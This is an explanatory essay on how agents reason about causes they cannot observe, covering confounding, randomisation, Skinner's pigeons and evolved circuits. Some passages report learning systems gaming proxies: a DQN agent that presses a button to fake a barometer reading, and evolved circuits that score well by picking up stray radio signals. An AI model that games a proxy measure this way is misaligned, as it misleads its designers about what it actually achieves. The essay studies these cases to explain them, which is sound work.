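# Can an agent reason about causes it cannot observe or model?

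## What does it mean for a factor to lie outside an agent's model?

An agent is anything that observes, acts and learns from the results, such as a person, an animal, a laboratory or a computer program. Agents rarely observe everything that affects whether their actions succeed. Humidity changes how dough behaves even if the baker doesn't measure it, and a program that times its own code gets slower results when other users load the same server. A hidden factor is a cause of the outcome that the agent does not observe.

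Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has included hidden factors since at least the 1920s, when the geneticist Sewall Wright had a term for them in his equations. No agent can measure everything around it, as *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) points out, so almost any pattern an agent observes could come from a common cause it does not see. Philosophers and decision theorists add a harder case, in which the agent has no concept of what is affecting it.

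### The two-grip robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot lifts cardboard boxes with one of two grips, A or B. The cardboard is dry in the morning and damp in the afternoon. Each grip succeeds on 80% of boxes in the morning and 40% in the afternoon. The robot has no clock or humidity sensor, and observes only which grip it used and whether the box came up. If half the boxes arrive in the morning, each grip succeeds on 60% of boxes over the whole day.

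The robot's strategy, which machine learning calls a policy, is the rule by which it chooses a grip from what it has observed. An example is "Keep the grip that just worked, switch after a failure." The robot also needs a hypothesis class, which is the set of ways it considers its world might be. Suppose its designer wrote software that treats each grip as a biased coin with a fixed chance of success. The hypothesis class then contains every pair of fixed success rates, such as 70% for A and 55% for B, and the robot shifts its belief among these pairs as results come in. The class does not include any world in which the success rates change at noon.

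A causal graph shows what influences what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An arrow marks only a possible influence, which may turn out to be zero. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the missing arrows are the stronger claims, because leaving one out rules out any influence. So the robot's graph has an arrow from grip to success even though the two grips are equally good.

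The last piece of notation is do(a), which stands for setting the action to *a* from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. In Pearl's construction one deletes the equation that ordinarily produces the action and writes a constant in its place. On the graph, this erases every arrow that points into the action. The effect of choosing grip A over grip B is then

P(success | do(A)) − P(success | do(B)) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

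P(success | A) is the success rate among the occasions when somebody happened to use A, and it can differ from P(success | do(A)). Lange and Kording count any model that distinguishes the two as a causal model, whatever its formalism.

### Four ways to be unable to model something

"The robot cannot model the hour" could describe at least four situations.

The factor may be unmeasured but representable. Suppose the designer adds a variable for whether the cardboard is dry or damp, but no sensor to measure it. The robot can still consider the hypothesis that boxes come in two conditions with different success rates, and work out what would follow. Many hidden variables in science are like this. Pearl describes background factors, such as genes or socio-economic conditions, as parts of physical reality that investigators often cannot measure precisely but still treat like any other variable.

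An unmeasured factor can also leave traces in what the agent does observe. Damp cardboard is heavier, so a robot that logs the current in its lifting motor measures the damp indirectly. Its record of successes also carries information, because it lifts many boxes in the same morning. Four successes in five consecutive lifts are about 5.3 times as likely in the morning as in the afternoon (0.8⁴ × 0.2 against 0.4⁴ × 0.6), so a robot with suitable hypotheses could guess from recent results which half of the day it is. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses the same idea for programs that learn by imitating an expert. Where the expert could see things that the records omit, the learner chooses its actions from the history of events, which carries some information about what is missing.

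The hour would leave no trace in the robot's records if a dispatcher called the robot for one box at a time, at random hours. Each lift would then have an independent 60% chance of success with either grip, and the records would have exactly the same statistics as those from a warehouse without damp where every lift has a 60% chance. An agent that already knew about the hours and the rates could still work out, after a success, that morning was twice as likely as afternoon, but this would not help it with the next box. A robot that did not know about the hour could not discover it from any number of such records, even though the chance of success is half as high in the afternoon as in the morning.

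Finally, the agent's hypothesis class may be unable to express the factor, as with the robot that assumes two fixed success rates. If the boxes arrive in their normal order again, the hour leaves plenty of traces, but over many days the robot's estimates will still settle near 60% for each grip. That rate is wrong at every hour of the day. The robot will attribute the long runs of afternoon failures to bad luck because none of its hypotheses allows another explanation. A clock would not help as long as the software has no variable for the time.

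An agent is misspecified when its hypothesis class does not contain the true world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that any agent that is part of its own world is prone to this, because it is smaller than the world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. The paper contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can keep every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. The usual justification of Bayesian learning assumes that an agent starts with all the possibilities and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot start with all of them.

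There is still a limit on how much worse the agent can predict than any hypothesis in its class. If it initially gave a hypothesis probability π, its total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log(1/π), where the loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For a hypothesis that started at one in a thousand, the excess is at most about 6.9, however long the agent goes on predicting. But this compares the agent only with hypotheses it already has, and for the robot the best of those is a 60% coin. Demski and Garrabrant also note that the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and it may misjudge hidden variables or the causal structure itself.

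Whether a factor leaves traces depends on the agent's surroundings and senses, but whether the agent can express it depends on its hypotheses, so either can be true without the other. For example, the time of day can leave clear traces that the fixed-rate robot cannot interpret. A designer can also include a variable for a factor that will never leave traces.

### Confounders and background causes

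It also matters whether the hidden factor touches the choice of action. Here are two graphs of the same warehouse.

```
  Background cause              Confounder

         hour                      hour
           |                      /    \
           v                     v      v
 grip --> success             grip --> success
```

In the left-hand graph, the hour influences the outcome but not the choice of grip, which makes it a background cause. This is the case when the robot strictly alternates between grips A and B. In the right-hand graph, the hour influences both, which makes it a confounder. For example, the robot might learn from an old log, kept in a month when human operators picked the grips. The morning operator liked grip A and used it for 90% of boxes, while the afternoon operator used it for 10%.

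The success rate of grip A in any log is

P(success | A) = P(morning | A) × 0.8 + P(afternoon | A) × 0.4.

When the grip is set from outside, the formula is the same, but the weights are the plain P(morning) and P(afternoon). If the hour is only a background cause, it is independent of the grip, so the two sets of weights are the same and both versions of the formula give 60%. In the operators' log the weights differ, because nine in ten uses of grip A were in the morning. A's success rate in the log is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%, and B's, with the weights swapped, is 44%. This puts A ahead by 32 points, even though the choice of grip has no effect on success.

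Pearl draws the same contrast for linear models with standardised variables. If β is the effect of the action, the observed covariance between action and outcome is β when the hidden influences on the two are unrelated. When those influences are related, their covariance is added to β. In the operators' log β is zero, so the whole difference comes from the covariance of the hidden influences. Shao gives an example from airline pricing. Holidays raise both ticket prices and sales, so a program that learns from the sales records may infer that raising prices always sells more tickets.

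The background cause halves the robot's afternoon successes and makes any short run of results noisy, but it does not bias the comparison between the grips. Randomisation means choosing actions by a chance device independent of everything else that affects the outcome. It is central to the subject because it stops the hour from influencing the choice of grip, and so from biasing the comparison.

Statisticians have found "confounder" hard to define. Traditionally, it meant roughly a variable that correlates with both the action and the outcome. Pearl objects that this includes variables that are not confounders. The pressure on the cardboard, for example, correlates with the choice of grip and with success, but only because pressure is part of how a grip works. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, note that adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce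 bias even when the variable comes before the action. They tested six candidate definitions against two requirements: adjusting for all the confounders should remove the confounding, and each confounder should help to remove or reduce it in some context. Only one definition met both. Under that definition, a confounder belongs to some set of factors, all preceding the action, that is sufficient to remove the confounding but would not be if any factor were dropped. The hour in the operators' log satisfies all six definitions, so the choice between them does not affect the robot example.

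If the operators' log is shuffled so that the order of the lifts is lost, it has the same statistics as a log from a warehouse where the hour makes no difference and grip A really does succeed 76% of the time and grip B 44%. VanderWeele and Shpitser conclude that, for the most part, nobody can test for confounding without experimental data or strong assumptions. Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that nobody can check by passive observation.

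### Mentioning what one cannot model

It seems paradoxical to say that a factor lies outside an agent's model. The speaker has to mention the factor, and mentioning it apparently gives it a place in a model. Either the factor could be modeled after all, or the sentence doesn't refer to anything.

Part of the puzzle goes away once we specify whose model we mean. The warehouse manager's model includes the hour and the robot's doesn't, and the manager can say so without contradiction, just as a dog's owner can say that the dog has no concept of Tuesday. It is harder to say whether an agent can truly think "something I have no notion of is affecting my results."

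An agent can reason about a factor it cannot model, because it can refer to a thing without being able to describe it. Physicians spoke of the cause of scurvy long before anyone had the concept of a vitamin, by which they meant whatever brought on the disease. "Whatever else affects whether the box comes up" works in the same way. Researchers in causal inference routinely refer to unknown causes like this, usually with the letter U. In an example about an invented drug for malaise, the lecture notes *Causality* let U stand for everything else that might be related to a patient's malaise, including things that investigators may not know they need to measure. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reproduces the standard definition of a causal model, in which background variables are those "determined by factors outside the model".

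One might suspect that such a placeholder is too empty to be of use. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove otherwise for cases like the robot's. Let the hidden factor be as complicated as you like, a continuous quantity or a thousand of them. Any particular value of it settles which grip gets used, A or B. It also settles how the box would respond to each grip, and there are only four possibilities:

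- the box comes up with either grip;
- it comes up only with A;
- it comes up only with B;
- it comes up with neither.

Two choices and four responses make eight combinations. Values of the hidden factor that share a combination have the same effect on everything in the graph, so we can merge them. A stand-in variable with eight values therefore reproduces every probability about grips and successes, including probabilities about what would have happened with the other grip. The theorem extends to any causal graph whose observed variables take finitely many values, though the number of values needed grows quickly. For three two-valued variables in a chain, with overlapping hidden causes, each hidden cause needs 32 values. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) gives a version in which a single discrete variable can replace all the hidden causes within each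 group of variables that those causes connect.

So the robot could have a variable for "everything else" without knowing that cardboard absorbs water. But it could not tell from the eight classes that moving the work to the morning or buying a dehumidifier might help. The shares of the classes describe one mix of conditions, which a wet month would change without warning. The construction also describes only a single lift, so it cannot represent that good and bad hours come in long stretches.

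Somebody has to add the placeholder, because none of the fixed-rate robot's hypotheses includes the possibility that something else is going on. This is unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to being uncertain about it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made a similar distinction famous in 2002 when he separated "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". A placeholder turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown, but only in the most general terms, and theories of unawareness differ on whether an agent can sensibly assign a probability to it.

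### What "reason about" can mean

The Royal Navy was preventing scurvy with lemon juice more than a century before chemists isolated vitamin C. An agent can evidently deal with a cause in one respect while remaining ignorant of it in others, so whether it can "reason about" a hidden factor depends on which of several things one is asking for:

- **Knowing that the factor exists.** The robot concludes that something besides the grip affects its success, with no idea what.
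- **Guarding against it.** The robot chooses its grips so that the hour cannot mislead it, or so that it does tolerably well whatever the hour does. It may hold no belief about the hour at all.
- **Bounding its effect.** The robot works out that hidden factors could account for at most so many points of the difference between A and B.
- **Giving it a probability.** The robot puts 10%, say, on the catch-all hypothesis, which is that something other than all its listed explanations is true.
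- **Identifying it.** The robot finds out that the trouble is damp cardboard.

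## How can an unseen cause make a strategy look better than it is?

In the operators' log, grip A leads grip B by 76% to 44%, although neither grip is better. Algebra shows what produces this 32-point gap and when such a gap disappears.

### The size of the bias

Let *m* be the share of all boxes that arrive in the morning, *m*_A the share of grip A's boxes that did, and *m*_B the share of grip B's. Let *d* be how much more often a lift succeeds in the morning than in the afternoon, which is 0.4 for both grips. Grip A's success rate in the log is its afternoon rate plus *m*_A × *d*. If somebody set the grip from outside, the rate would be the afternoon rate plus *m* × *d*. The log therefore flatters A by (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 16 points, and by the same reasoning it does B down by 16. When we subtract one grip from the other, *m* cancels:

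difference in the log = effect of the grip + (*m*_A − *m*_B) × *d*

For the operators' log this is 0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

The second term is the bias. Its first factor measures how closely the hour is tied to the choice of grip, and its second measures how much the hour affects success. If both operators had used A equally often, the first factor would be zero and the log would give an unbiased comparison, however much damp cardboard affected success. The bias would also disappear if the cardboard were waterproof, because the second factor would then be zero, whatever the operators' habits.

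The same holds for a hidden factor with any number of values, and for grips that suffer differently from damp. The amount by which a log flatters A is then the sum, over every value *h* of the hidden factor, of

[P(h | A) − P(h)] × P(success | A, h).

If the hidden factor does not affect the choice, every square bracket is zero. If it does not affect success, the right-hand probability is the same for every *h*, so we can take it outside the sum. The brackets then add up to zero, because each set of probabilities adds up to one.

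A bias of this size can reverse a real difference. Suppose an engineer improves grip B so that it lifts 90% of boxes in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, ten points better than A at both times. In a log kept by the same two operators, B now succeeds 54% of the time, but A still leads by 22 points. Collecting more data won't correct this. With 10,000 lifts, half with each grip, the chance error in the gap is only about one point, so the manager would be very confident, and wrong, that A is better.

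### How a learner produces the correlation itself

The same problem can arise without operators. Suppose the robot starts the day with grip A, keeps a running average for each grip, and stays with A until A's average drops to 65%. It then tries B on ten boxes, and after that uses whichever grip has the better average. Fifty boxes arrive in the morning and fifty in the afternoon, and for simplicity, each batch succeeds at exactly its expected rate.

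By noon A has lifted 40 boxes out of 50. In the afternoon it lifts only 12 of the next 30, which lowers its average to 65% (52 out of 80). The robot tries B, which lifts four boxes out of ten, so it goes back to A. Over the following days A's average drifts down towards 60% but stays well above B's 40%, so the robot never uses B again, though it would have settled on B if it had started with B. Half of A's boxes came in the morning and none of B's did, so the formula gives a bias of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 points, which equals the gap between A and B in the robot's records.

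The rule sensibly tries both grips and gives the second a reasonable trial, but it uses past results to choose the robot's next grip. Because the hour affects those results, it also affects the choice, which turns it from a background cause into a confounder. Choosing the grip by coin flip would prevent this.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described what happens when hungry birds receive food regardless of what they do. He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock moved a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds.

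Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor. Skinner did not see any of these habits to a noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

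Skinner's explanation resembles the story of the robot and grip A. The bird happens to be making some movement when the food arrives, so it makes that movement more often, which makes the next delivery more likely to coincide with it. The habits could be very persistent. One bird that got food once a minute learned to hop sideways. After Skinner switched off the clock that timed the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped.

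Skinner conceded that behaviour and food were not entirely unrelated. A clock that delivers food every 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons tend to do 15 seconds after eating. The time since the last meal is a confounder because it influences what the bird is doing and also determines whether food is about to come, while the bird's movements have no effect on the food.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure with much closer observation in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. Each of four pigeons received free food over 72 to 137 daily sessions, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer pressed buttons to record what each bird did, which let the experimenters calculate how likely each activity was in each second after a meal.

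The birds settled into routines with two parts. Soon after eating, they did things that varied from bird to bird, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. Later in the interval, they pecked at the wall around the food opening until the food came. All four birds ended up pecking, which would be odd if each had picked up its habit by accident.

The way the pecking began fits Skinner's account even less well. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else, and food coincided with this behaviour more often than with any other. Accidental reward should have strengthened it, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird never pecked in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that pigeons, which peck at food, come to peck when food is due, much as Pavlov's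 dogs salivated at a signal. They thought this described most of their birds but was not a complete explanation.

The pigeons had also evidently learned something about when food was likely, even though they could not see the timer. On the irregular schedule, food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after the last delivery, and two of the birds pecked slightly less during part of that gap.

The next careful repetition supported neither account. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) fed four pigeons every 15 seconds, as Skinner had. All four did nearly the same things. They often circled away from the hopper just after it closed, then bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped their breasts against the hopper wall. None pecked the wall. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the birds were performing parts of their natural search for food. When they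 put the hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the pigeons circled as if foraging on the ground.

A review by Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, argues against accidental reward as the explanation. Among other evidence, it cites experiments in which pigeons first learned to peck a key for food and then got the food whether or not they pecked. If accidental reward were the explanation, pecks that happened to precede food should have kept the habit going, but in many of these experiments pecking fell almost to zero. Skinner stood by his observation in his book *Upon Further Reflection*, where he wrote that he was "quite sure" of it and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration.

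Few people dispute that pigeons fed on a timer behave in stereotyped ways, but it is much more doubtful that they do so because they mistake food that arrives by coincidence for a reward for their behavior. Skinner's pigeons are a weaker example of this mistake than their fame suggests. All of these experiments also used very few birds.

The evidence from people is more direct, because experimenters can ask them what they think caused an outcome. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* describes a task by Griffiths and colleagues in which volunteers pressed a switch on about half the trials, and a bulb lit up about 60% of the time whether they pressed it or not. When volunteers then rated how much the light depended on the switch, those with more superstitious beliefs tended to give higher ratings. According to *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, people in such tasks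 report a causal link more often when the outcome is common, but they are no better at telling real links from absent ones.

The light-switch task had no confounder, so people can draw the wrong conclusion even when the comparison is fair. Telling them that it is fair may not help. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) told half their participants that patients had been randomly chosen to receive a treatment. Those participants were as likely as the others to see an effect that didn't exist.

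### The dog and the barometer

A learning program can make the mistake without a pigeon's instincts. Ashton (2020) built a small simulation to show this in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*. Campbell-Goodhart's law is the social scientists' observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

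The program plays a dog in Scotland about to go for a walk. It earns 8 points for going out without a coat in sunshine and 4 for wearing a coat in rain, and loses 8 for wearing a coat in sunshine or going without one in rain. The weather depends on the air pressure, which the dog cannot see, but a barometer in the house reads it with 90% accuracy. High pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can go out at once or give up a point to wait for a new reading. It can also give up a point to press a button that sets the barometer's next reading to high but does not affect the weather.

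In the first version, the pressure in each period is equally likely to be high or low, whatever it was before. A genuine high reading means an 82% chance of sun (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and going out without a coat earns about 5.1 points on average. Pressing the button makes the reading high regardless of the pressure, so the chance of sun is 50% and the same walk earns nothing on average. In the notation of causal inference, P(sun | high) is 0.82 and P(sun | do(high)) is 0.5. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading and then leave without a coat.

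Ashton trained two standard learning methods, DQN and A2C, ten times each. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then walk out without a coat. A2C learned to wait in all ten. The DQN runs averaged 2.05 points and the A2C runs 4.15. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time, so it had failed because the pressure was hidden, not because the task was too difficult.

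Ashton hypothesizes that DQN failed because of how it stores experience. It learns from batches sampled from a memory of past steps. In this simulation, each step included the barometer reading but not whether the dog had just pressed the button, so DQN averaged walks after genuine readings together with walks after forced ones. Pressing always produces a high reading, while waiting does so only half the time, so pressing appeared to lead to sunny walks more often than waiting. A2C learns only from steps taken with its current strategy. If it starts pressing the button, the low-reward walks that follow count directly against that strategy.

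The experiment used small networks from 2020 with their default settings and no memory of earlier actions, and Ashton suggested trying a network with memory. A learner that remembered pressing the button could distinguish the two kinds of high reading. Bontrager and colleagues (2019), in *Superstition in the Network*, had already tested A2C on four video games designed to mislead players, and several reliably deceived it, so its success here does not mean that it is generally hard to fool.

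### Circuits that worked for unplanned reasons

Pressing the button never made the sun come out. In other cases, a strategy does produce the result, but for a reason its designer's model leaves out.

Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that no engineer designed. Thompson wanted part of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's array of logic cells. Each cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, and the tones' cycles were about 100,000 times longer than that.

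Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure the corner. His computer loaded each setting onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored how well the output separated them. The algorithm then built the next generation from the better settings, recombining some and making random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the last faults were gone and the output switched cleanly from one voltage to the other.

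To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Some of the cells that he could not fix without harming performance had no path of connections to the output, so they must have influenced their neighbours other than through the normal wiring. The search scored circuits running on the physical chip, so it could select circuits that relied on electrical properties of the transistors that digital designers take care not to use. Bird and Layzell later reported in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit's timing depended on a subtle analogue property, possibly the small unintended capacitance between parts of the chip. A circuit that relies on such properties is tied to the conditions in which it evolved. Temperature affected the behaviour of Thompson's circuit, and it worked less well when he moved it to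 another part of the chip.

In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a stranger case. Layzell had tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Such circuits hardly ever oscillate by chance, so he also gave credit for strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of his 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial.

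Even the proper oscillators depended on things that nobody had put into the design. When the experimenters swapped transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had failed when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because current was reaching earth through it.

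The soldering iron was a background cause, on for every test, so the comparison between circuits was fair and the winners really were better in that laboratory. Their scores did not show how they would perform elsewhere.

### Brightness and traffic

A hidden factor can also make a strategy look better than it is by linking two things the agent observes. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program learning to drive. The program observes the brightness of the scene and the density of traffic. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the sun and the rhythm of human activity, which the program does not observe. In training, the roads are busy by day and quiet at night, so the program may learn to drive as if darkness meant an empty road. This works until a special event fills the roads one night.

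In 2023, researchers tested the idea on simulated robot tasks. In one version of a block-lifting task, the red block was always on the right during training and always on the left in the test. SAC, a standard method, succeeded with the training arrangement but failed with the new one. The researchers' own version succeeded with both. It adds a learned table of which observed features it may use to predict what happens next, so it can ignore a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. The researchers chose which changes to test, so the results do not show that the method would still work if a correlation they had not considered changed.

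Having the driver act at random during training would not have exposed this problem, because the roads would still have been busy in daylight and quiet in the dark.

### False credit and credit for the wrong reason

A strategy gets false credit when the outcome would have been just as good without it. Grip A's lead in the log is false credit, and so is any credit the dog gives the button for sunshine. A strategy gets credit for the wrong reason when it does bring about the outcome, but only because of a condition that the agent or its designer left out of the model. Thompson's circuit did separate the tones, and the evolved radio did produce the signal that earned its score, though it deserved no credit as an oscillator.

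Both look like ordinary success to the agent. *Superstition in the Machine* (Riegler, 2007) argues that the same mental processes produce sound generalisation and superstition, and that from the inside there is no difference between them. But they need different tests, as a third grip for the warehouse robot shows.

Grip C has a rubber pad that clings to damp cardboard. It lifts 90% of damp boxes but only 50% of dry ones. The manager tests it against grip A in a wet month, when every box is damp, and chooses between them by coin flip. C lifts 90% of the boxes and A lifts 40%. The effect is real and accurately measured, with no confounding, because the boxes were equally damp whichever grip the robot used. The manager decides that the pad must press harder, and orders it for every warehouse. In the first dry month, C lifts 50% of boxes, while A would have lifted 80%.

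Assigning grips by coin flip would have removed grip A's false lead over grip B, but it confirms grip C's lead over A, and so would repeating the trial in the same wet month. To find the mistake, the manager has to keep the grip the same and change the surroundings, as somebody did by unplugging the soldering iron. The manager has to guess which part of the surroundings to change, because the part that matters is missing from the manager's model.

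## Does experimenting protect an agent from causes it cannot see?

A three-line proof shows that the coin flip protects the robot's comparison from every other cause independent of the coin just as well as it does from the hour, even if nobody suspects that the cause matters.

### Why a coin is enough

Let A be the action and R the reward, say 1 for a lifted box and 0 for a dropped one. U stands for everything else that affects the reward, and E for an average. Then

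E[R | A = a] = Σ P(u | a) × E[R | a, u]

= Σ P(u) × E[R | a, u]

= E[R | do(a)],

where each sum runs over all the values u that U can take.

The first line sorts the occasions on which the agent took action *a* by the value of U at the time, which one can do with any average. The second line follows because the coin is independent of U, so grip A gets the same mix of conditions as the warehouse as a whole, and P(u | a) equals P(u). The last line is the definition of setting the action from outside. None of these steps requires anyone to list the values of U, measure them or name them.

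In the warehouse, if a coin flip chooses the grip, both grips should lift 60% of boxes. After the engineer improves grip B, the operators' log still puts A ahead by 22 points, but with coin flips B should lift 70% of boxes and A 60%, a difference that matches the ten points the improvement adds.

R. A. Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, built a theory of experiments on this idea, first in a 1926 paper and then in his book *The Design of Experiments* (1935). *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (Senn, 2026) cites an earlier randomised study, by Peirce and Jastrow in 1884, but credits Fisher with making randomisation part of a general theory of inference. According to *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), Fisher randomised to get rid of unobserved confounders, many of which an experimenter cannot know about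 beforehand.

Fisher's best-known example is a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and must pick the four with milk first. If she cannot tell, her chance of getting all four right is 1 in 70. The cups will also differ in temperature, in strength and in ways that nobody has thought of, but these differences can match which cups had milk first only by luck, and the 1 in 70 includes that luck.

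Doctors took longer to accept randomisation. Austin Bradford Hill helped design the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, which did much to establish the method in medicine. Senn quotes him later admitting that he left out the word "randomization" because it might have scared the doctors off.

*Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2018) sharply criticizes how people use such trials, but calls the basic theorem remarkable for assuming so little. The theorem needs no model of the other causes, and it allows the action to affect every case differently. It does require that no other cause becomes correlated with the action after the coin flip. Suppose a worker distrusts grip A and steadies the box whenever the robot selects it. The trial still correctly measures what happens in this warehouse when the robot selects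 A, but part of that effect is due to the worker.

The theorem is also only about averages. If each grip lifts 60% of boxes, both might lift the same boxes, or A alone might lift 40% of boxes and B alone another 40%. The robot cannot distinguish these cases, however many coin flips it uses to choose a grip, because it never tries both grips on the same box under the same conditions.

The coin must also have the same odds in all conditions. Suppose a programmer makes the robot choose grip A with 90% probability in the morning and 10% in the afternoon. Chance now decides every grip, but the robot's totals will still match the operators' log, with 76% for A and 44% for B. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (Sävje, 2021) argues that many practitioners overlook this, and that randomisation is useful only to investigators who know or can reconstruct how the assignment worked.

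Here the robot only needs to record the probabilities it used each time. It can then count each lift with A as one divided by the probability of choosing A that time. Suppose 50 boxes arrive in the morning and 50 in the afternoon. Grip A gets 45 of the morning boxes and lifts 36, which count as 36 ÷ 0.9, or 40. It gets 5 of the afternoon boxes and lifts 2, which count as 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20. The robot gets the right answer, 60 out of 100, without knowing why its probabilities changed at noon.

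### What the coin costs

Only an endless series of trials is certain to give exactly 60% for each grip. With *n* lifts per grip, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*).

This error is about 22 points for ten lifts per grip and about 5 points for 200. After ten lifts each, the measured success rates of two equally good grips will differ by 30 points or more about a quarter of the time. A 30-point gap is nearly as large as the false lead in the operators' log, but chance gaps favour B as often as A, and they shrink as the robot collects more data. They shrink slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many lifts. The robot would need about 350 lifts with each grip to have an 80% chance of detecting the improved grip B's ten-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level.

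Some of this error comes from the hour. Suppose ten boxes arrive in the morning and ten in the afternoon, and the robot assigns ten of the twenty to each grip at random. In about 18% of such trials, one grip gets at least seven of the ten morning boxes. With a split of seven to three, the hour alone gives that grip an expected lead of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. Deaton and Cartwright note that epidemiologists call this "random confounding", and that randomisation does not limit its size in a single trial, though it tends to be smaller in larger trials.

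In a short trial, then, the coin replaces an error that always goes in the same direction with one that may be just as large but can go in either direction. However, the robot can now work out how large the error is likely to be. The standard error of 22 points already allows for an unlucky split between morning and afternoon, because the effect of the hour is part of the variation from one lift to the next. The manager could not have known from the operators' log to allow for an error of 32 points.

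### Trials close together in time

The robot can do better by comparing lifts in pairs. It takes two boxes that arrive one after the other, flips a coin to decide which grip goes first, uses the other grip on the next box, and records the difference. Suppose a hidden factor adds some amount f(t) to the outcome at time t, whichever grip the robot uses. Then within each pair

result of A − result of B = effect of the grip + [f(t_A) − f(t_B)] + noise.

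If f changes slowly, it has almost the same value for two lifts a few seconds apart, so the bracket is close to zero. In a day of 100 boxes, at most one pair straddles noon. The cancellation works equally well for humidity, motor wear and anything else that drifts over hours or days, whether or not anyone knows about it.

This helps more when more of the noise changes slowly. In the warehouse, the hour accounts for only a sixth of the variation from lift to lift, and the rest is random from box to box. So with ten pairs, the standard error falls only from 22 points to 20.

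On a shared computer, pairing can make a much larger difference. Suppose a programmer wants to know whether a new version of a program is 0.1 seconds faster than the old one. Over the day, other users' jobs add anywhere from zero to two seconds to a run, and each run also varies by about 0.1 seconds for no visible reason. To bring the standard error down to 0.05 seconds, the programmer needs about 275 runs of each version if they run at unrelated random times, but only eight pairs if they run back to back.

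The coin is still useful for deciding which goes first in each pair. If A always went first and the cardboard grew steadily damper, A would have a small advantage in every pair. The first version of a program to run may also leave data in memory that speeds up the second, and a random order gives each version this benefit about equally often. Pairing doesn't cancel a factor that changes within seconds, so the robot can guard against it only with the coin and a large number of lifts.

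Experimenters can randomise within similar pairs. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) gives the example of twins. Flipping a coin separately for each person will sometimes treat both twins in one pair and neither in another. Flipping once per pair, to choose which twin is treated, avoids this. According to the paper, control is what matters, and randomisation provides it on average where exact control is impossible. In a cross-over trial, each patient takes both treatments in turn, so the treatments can be compared within the same person.

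Whoever analyses the results has to account for the pairing. Senn (2013), in *Indefinite irrelevance*, compares two analyses of a cross-over trial. The one that ignores which measurements come from the same patient gives a wider margin of error, because it allows for differences between patients that cannot affect the result in this kind of trial.

### Is an agent's own experience already an experiment?

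A machine that learns by trial and error chooses its own actions, so it may not need to randomize them. Schulte and Poupart argue roughly this in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024). In their view, an agent that learns from its own actions is "transparent to itself", meaning that it is aware of whatever causes its choices. It therefore observes any factor that influences both its choice and the reward, and can compare actions on occasions when that factor was the same.

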